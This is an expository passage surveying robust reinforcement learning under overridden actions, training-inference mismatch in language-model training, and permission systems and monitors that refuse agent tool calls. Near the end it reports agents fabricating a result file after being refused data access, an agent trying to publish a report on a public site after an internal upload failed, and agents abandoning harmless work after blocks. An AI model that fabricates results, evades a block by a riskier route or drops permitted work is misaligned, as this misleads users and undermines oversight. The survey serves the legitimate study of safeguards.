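The main objection to worst-case planning is that it protects against unlikely events by making the agent perform poorly the rest of the time. As in the freezing robot problem, a delivery robot that expects an adversary to choose 10 percent of its moves might refuse to use a busy pavement. *Safe But Not Sorry* (2026), a paper on overly conservative safety critics, raises a similar concern about training. It argues that safe learning must enforce limits without eliminating the exploration that leads to good policies.

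Experiments give conflicting estimates of how much performance this approach loses when there are no disturbances. Tessler and colleagues found that their models usually improved performance even then. In Nie and colleagues' tests, the better of the same two models earned 87 percent less reward than TD3 on Ant, 85 percent less on HalfCheetah, 34 percent less on Walker and 9 percent less on Hopper. Tessler and colleagues compared their models with DDPG, a weaker algorithm than TD3, which may explain some of the difference. Nie and colleagues also tuned their own method for each task, and an adversary with unsuitable settings can ruin training, as happened on the inverted pendulum. The losses on Ant and HalfCheetah are so large that they seem more likely to come from a failure to learn than from a cautious but competent policy.

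When a robust learner scores higher than an ordinary one without disturbances, as the exploration-conscious agents often did in their tests, the ordinary learner must have missed a better policy. The robust method has then improved training, through broader exploration or a smoother policy, and its advantage might shrink if the ordinary algorithm improved.

How much an agent loses by being cautious also depends on the alternatives. On the cliff grid it loses little, because the safe route is only slightly longer. If the only way to the goal ran along the edge, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would stay at the start.

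### Setting the level of pessimism

The parameters α, β and κ are probabilities per decision, so a sensible value depends on how often the agent decides. If a robot selects 30 actions per second and is likely to be pushed once per minute, with each push lasting one step, an override occurs on one step in 1,800, or about 0.06 percent. Setting α to 0.1 would prepare the robot for three overrides per second. But if each push lasts half a second, it overrides 15 steps in a row. These models draw each override independently, so with α at 0.06 percent such a run has almost no probability, and the robot would be unprepared for it.

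The setting also has to reflect how harmful the overrides are. In the earlier example, β = 0.026 had the same effect as 10 percent random moves. A designer who sets β to the failure rate of a motor that fails at random will therefore get a policy that is too cautious. With the κ-operator, the designer can specify the random fault directly.

An exact value is often unnecessary, because the best policy changes only at certain thresholds. Suppose an override on the cliff grid always moves the agent down, and the agent climbs back to its row after each push. A rough calculation of steps and falls gives the best route for each assumed rate:

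| Assumed rate of overrides | Best route |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.2 percent | Along the edge |
| About 0.2 to 4 percent | Along the middle row |
| Above about 4 percent | Along the top row |

An agent that assumes a rate of 10 percent when the true rate is 5 percent still takes the right route. If the true rate is 1 percent, it loses only about 2 points per episode. An agent that assumes zero loses about 10 points per episode at a true rate of 1 percent and nearly 70 at 5 percent. On this grid, overestimating the rate loses far fewer points than underestimating it, which helps to explain why Klima and colleagues' methods did well with the wrong κ.

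The thresholds are unknown for robots, and an adversary that is too strong can stop the agent from learning anything. Nie and colleagues tested policies against disturbances of up to 0.2 and found that training with limits of 0.20 to 0.25 worked best. Limits near 0.20 were better against weak disturbances, and limits near 0.25 were better against strong ones. A designer could train with a few limits around the disturbance the robot is likely to meet, then compare the resulting policies with and without disturbances.

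### From adversaries to random noise and monitors

The probabilistic model does give a guarantee for overrides other than the adversary's. Let V_α^π be the return of policy π against the worst adversary. If the executed policy π̇ satisfies

$$\dot\pi(a \mid s) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) \quad\text{for every state and action,}$$

then its return is at least V_α^π. The condition means that whatever replaces the agent's actions does so with a probability of at most α in every state, and the adversary has already considered every way of doing that. Ten percent of uniformly random moves satisfy it with α = 0.1. The guarantee is only a minimum, though. A policy trained for random moves may earn more under them.

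For random noise, the evidence from robots is weaker than it looks from the raw scores. Nie and colleagues' method scored higher than TD3 under random disturbances on all four robots, but mostly because it also scored higher without them. On Hopper it did reduce the loss from disturbances, from 32 percent of the return to 5 percent. On Walker neither method lost more than 1 percent, and on Ant and HalfCheetah the new method lost a slightly larger share than TD3.

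Conversely, training with random noise does not reliably protect an agent against attacks. It tripled TD3's return under the strongest attack on Ant but made no difference on HalfCheetah. In a separate test with PPO on Walker, it lowered the return under attack from 1,319 to 899.

A safety monitor breaks the condition above, because it may override the same selection every time. For the robot beside the kerb, straight is worth 10, left 8, stop 6 and right −20. An adversary with 10 percent of the moves makes this state worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The true value is 6 if a monitor always stops the robot there and 10 if it never intervenes, so the adversarial estimate is too high in the first case and too low in the second. No single α corrects both errors. The estimate also includes the risk of a turn over the kerb, which a working monitor would prevent.

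The κ-operator can represent such a monitor if the designer knows where it acts and what it does, by giving the brake a probability of 1 in those states. Otherwise, training with the monitor in place is more direct. Adversarial training might still help a policy recover from unfamiliar positions after a monitor's correction, as with the humanoid that bent sharply forwards. Klima, Tessler, Liu, Nie and their colleagues did not test this, since their experiments used attacks, random actions and altered masses but no safety monitors.

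## Altered and refused actions in language-model agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token counts as an action and the text so far is the state. Many models also act as agents by writing tool calls, which are requests for a program to run a command, edit a file or send a payment. For these agents, the natural unit of action is the whole call, because nothing outside the conversation changes until the program carries it out.

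Overrides can affect a language-model agent's tokens or its tool calls. During training, the text-generation software may sample tokens with probabilities slightly different from those the learner assumes. During use, a permission system may refuse a tool call.

### Two programs that disagree about one model

Reinforcement learning for language models usually runs two programs on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An inference engine, such as vLLM, generates responses quickly, and a trainer, such as FSDP, computes the updates. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that the two can give the same token different probabilities. With π for the trainer's distribution and π̇ for the engine's, the simplest policy-gradient update becomes

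$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\dot\pi}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\big]$$

The rule is correct only if the two distributions are equal.

The training and inference programs can assign different probabilities to the same token because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Quantizing the inference engine, which means storing its numbers at lower precision to save time, widens the gap. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, a rounding error can even change which sub-networks the model uses. The average gap is small, but according to *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the two probabilities for a single token can differ by as much as 1.0, which means one program assigns it a probability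 of 1 and the other 0.

With a safety monitor, a policy-gradient learner can avoid computing the wrong gradient by storing the action it selected. The trainer cannot do that here because it never selects tokens. It can only record how likely the engine was to draw each token.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a small gap can distort learning. When a model samples from its own distribution, the term ∇log π averages to zero at every point in the text, because the probabilities always sum to one. When the engine does the sampling, the average is

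$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\dot\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\big] = -\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\dot\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

where KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. The update multiplies this average by the expected advantage. Partway through a promising answer, it therefore pulls the model towards the engine's distribution, and after a mistake it pushes the model away, whichever token was the good one. Li and colleagues call this the drift.

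### The importance ratio and its truncation

The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by an importance ratio:

$$k = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\dot\pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad \sum_a \dot\pi(a \mid s)\,k\,f(a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,f(a)$$

If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the engine gives it 0.2, the token turns up two thirds as often as it should, so it gets a weight of 1.5. But if the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, the weight is 500, and one rare token can dominate an update. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculated a bound on the resulting error for a mixture-of-experts model. With the exact ratio, the bound was more than twenty times as large as the corresponding bound without correction.

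Yao and colleagues therefore truncate the ratio, replacing k with min(k, C) for a fixed cap C. This adds some bias but reduces noise. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that truncation stabilises training even with an aggressively quantized engine. A related method, IcePop, discards every token whose ratio falls outside a fixed interval.

A fixed cap mostly affects tokens about which the model is unsure. Yu and colleagues show this by rewriting the ratio as

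$$k = p + (1-p)\,D$$

where p is the trainer's probability and D is the trainer's odds for the token divided by the engine's. If D is 3, k is 2.8 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. A cap of 2 truncates the first and leaves the second alone, although the two programs disagree equally about both. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap of 1 + λ(1−p), which is tighter for confident tokens. It gave the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested.

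Each ratio corrects the choice of one token. The engine also chose the text before and after that token, and the reward depends on that text. The learner's choice of a token is therefore evaluated as if the engine will choose all the later ones. Multiplying the ratios across a whole response would also correct for the surrounding text, but a response of 1,000 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.01, would get a weight of about 21,000.

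### Stale weights and collapse

The engine may also be out of date. To save time, many systems let it go on generating text with old weights while the trainer updates the new ones. Li and colleagues separate the two sources of error:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\dot\pi} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\dot\pi}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

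The numerical discrepancy stays about the same size throughout training, but the policy lag can grow because a biased update moves the trainer further from the engine, which biases the next update.

A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, was trained for 40 steps on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct test answers. "Centring" subtracts the average that causes the drift. The stale engine kept its initial weights throughout.

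| Correction | Quantized engine | Stale engine | Quantized and stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Truncated ratio | 43.2 | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| Centring | 46.5 | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 | 30.5 |

The model scored 8.2 before training and 46.5 after training with a matching engine. Without a correction, staleness destroyed even the ability the model started with. With three runs per setting and only 64 test puzzles, differences of a few points mean little. Li and colleagues' own method also refreshes the engine's weights when a few large ratios begin to dominate. It did no better than the last row on this model, but on a larger one it prevented collapses that the other corrections did not.

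*Beyond Precision* (2026) also found that truncating or discarding ratios sometimes only delays a collapse, and it proposes scheduling the learning rate instead. Other fixes reduce the numerical gap itself, for example by using a more precise number format or by making both programs use the same sub-networks. These avoid the trade-off between bias and noise but do not address stale weights.

### Rules that refuse tool calls

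Overrides are easier to see once the model is in use. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for writing rules that a program checks before an agent acts. Each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, execute a predefined action or have the model reconsider.

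Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent risky instructions in 25 categories. It wrote 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 percent. In two categories, the agent's programs didn't contain the flaw the instructions asked for, and leaving those categories out raises the share flagged to 91 percent. The researchers then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

In tests with a household robot, the rules cut the share of hazardous tasks it completed from as much as 79 percent to zero in all ten categories. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. People wrote these rules with the listed dangers in mind, so the results don't show how the rules would handle a danger no one had foreseen. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from examples, its rules caught 71 percent of the risky cases.

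*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract rules from policy documents. For each action, the system retrieves the relevant rules and establishes the facts they depend on. It then scores how well the situation satisfies the rules with and without the action, giving more weight to important rules. If the action lowers the score by more than a set tolerance, the system labels it unsafe, explains why and lists the broken rules.

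On recorded web tasks, ShieldAgent judged about 91 percent of cases correctly and wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of the safe ones. Each case took about half a minute, whereas AgentSpec's checks take milliseconds. When ShieldAgent gave a working agent feedback at each step, the share of successful GitLab tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8 to 50.7 percent. Chen and colleagues do not report how many tasks succeeded, so it is unknown whether the extra compliance came with fewer successes.

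### How a refusal reaches the agent

Anthropic's *permission modes*, the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a system that combines rules with a learned classifier. The user's rules can allow an action, deny it or require the system to ask the user first. If no rule applies, the system permits reading and most edits in the project folder, and a second model judges nearly all other actions. When that model blocks an action, the agent usually receives only the name of the broken rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, the action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

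According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the refusal also includes an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Asking a person to approve actions is not necessarily safer than using a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people refused a planted dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. However, the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects.

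Other designs do not tell the agent why an action was refused. *KAIJU* (2026) returns only a generic failure, so that the model cannot learn the policy's limits. Giving no sign of failure would be riskier, because an agent might continue as if the call had worked. In 1,920 trials, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that whether agents notice a failed tool depends on whether they receive an explicit error.

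### What agents do next

Unlike the robot stuck at the wall, whose policy has no memory, a language model receives the refusal as part of its input, so its next action can differ even though its weights have not changed. But like the robot, it has to continue from a situation it did not choose, and it may do so badly. If developers train the model on episodes that contain refusals, the learning rule matters again, and the model may learn to rely on the monitor.

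Few studies measure what agents do after a veto. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, made one of the most direct comparisons, using simulated customer-service tasks and five Qwen models. One version of their monitor said only that the call had not run, and another also named the broken rule and gave a hint:

| | No monitor | Bare refusal | Refusal with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
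| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |
| Tasks completed (%) | 72.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |

Giving reasons for refusals reduced pointless repetition. One of the smaller models tried each refused action about 1.9 times when given no reason and 1.4 times when given one. Reasons also helped more agents meet the missing requirement, for instance by asking the customer to confirm. Agents still recovered only 9 percent of refused actions, partly because some of those actions should never have happened. The difference in completed tasks between the two kinds of refusal could be due to chance.

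The position of the message in the conversation also matters. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested whether models stop after an error they cannot fix. Llama-3.3-70B stopped 95 percent of the time when it received the ordinary error. When the researchers deleted the failed call and attached a note to the user's earlier request, it stopped 2 percent of the time. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message, it always stopped.

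In a smaller test, a data service refused access to a coding agent. Without a note, the agent reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a made-up result file in 5. When a note told it to stop and inform the user, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and made nothing up. Advice does not always help. In *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), recovery advice changed the success rate by −8.3, 0.0 and +1.1 percentage points in three comparisons, although a revised version later did better.

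Benchmarks of broken tools provide indirect evidence. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with a prompt that warned of possible failures. The models recovered from 81 percent of temporary errors, which a retry fixes, but from only 38 percent of permanent ones. A permanent error is closer to a refusal, because the agent has to find another route or give up. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 18 points in ordinary task success but only 5 points in recovery.

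In tests of *AgentGuard* (2026), a set of learned rules for coding agents, reviewers counted 129 cases where the rules prevented abnormal behaviour. But in 55 runs, the agent gave up on some harmless work that it could still have completed.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) points out that an agent that finds another route may choose a more dangerous one, since the alternative can lack the original's protections. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.
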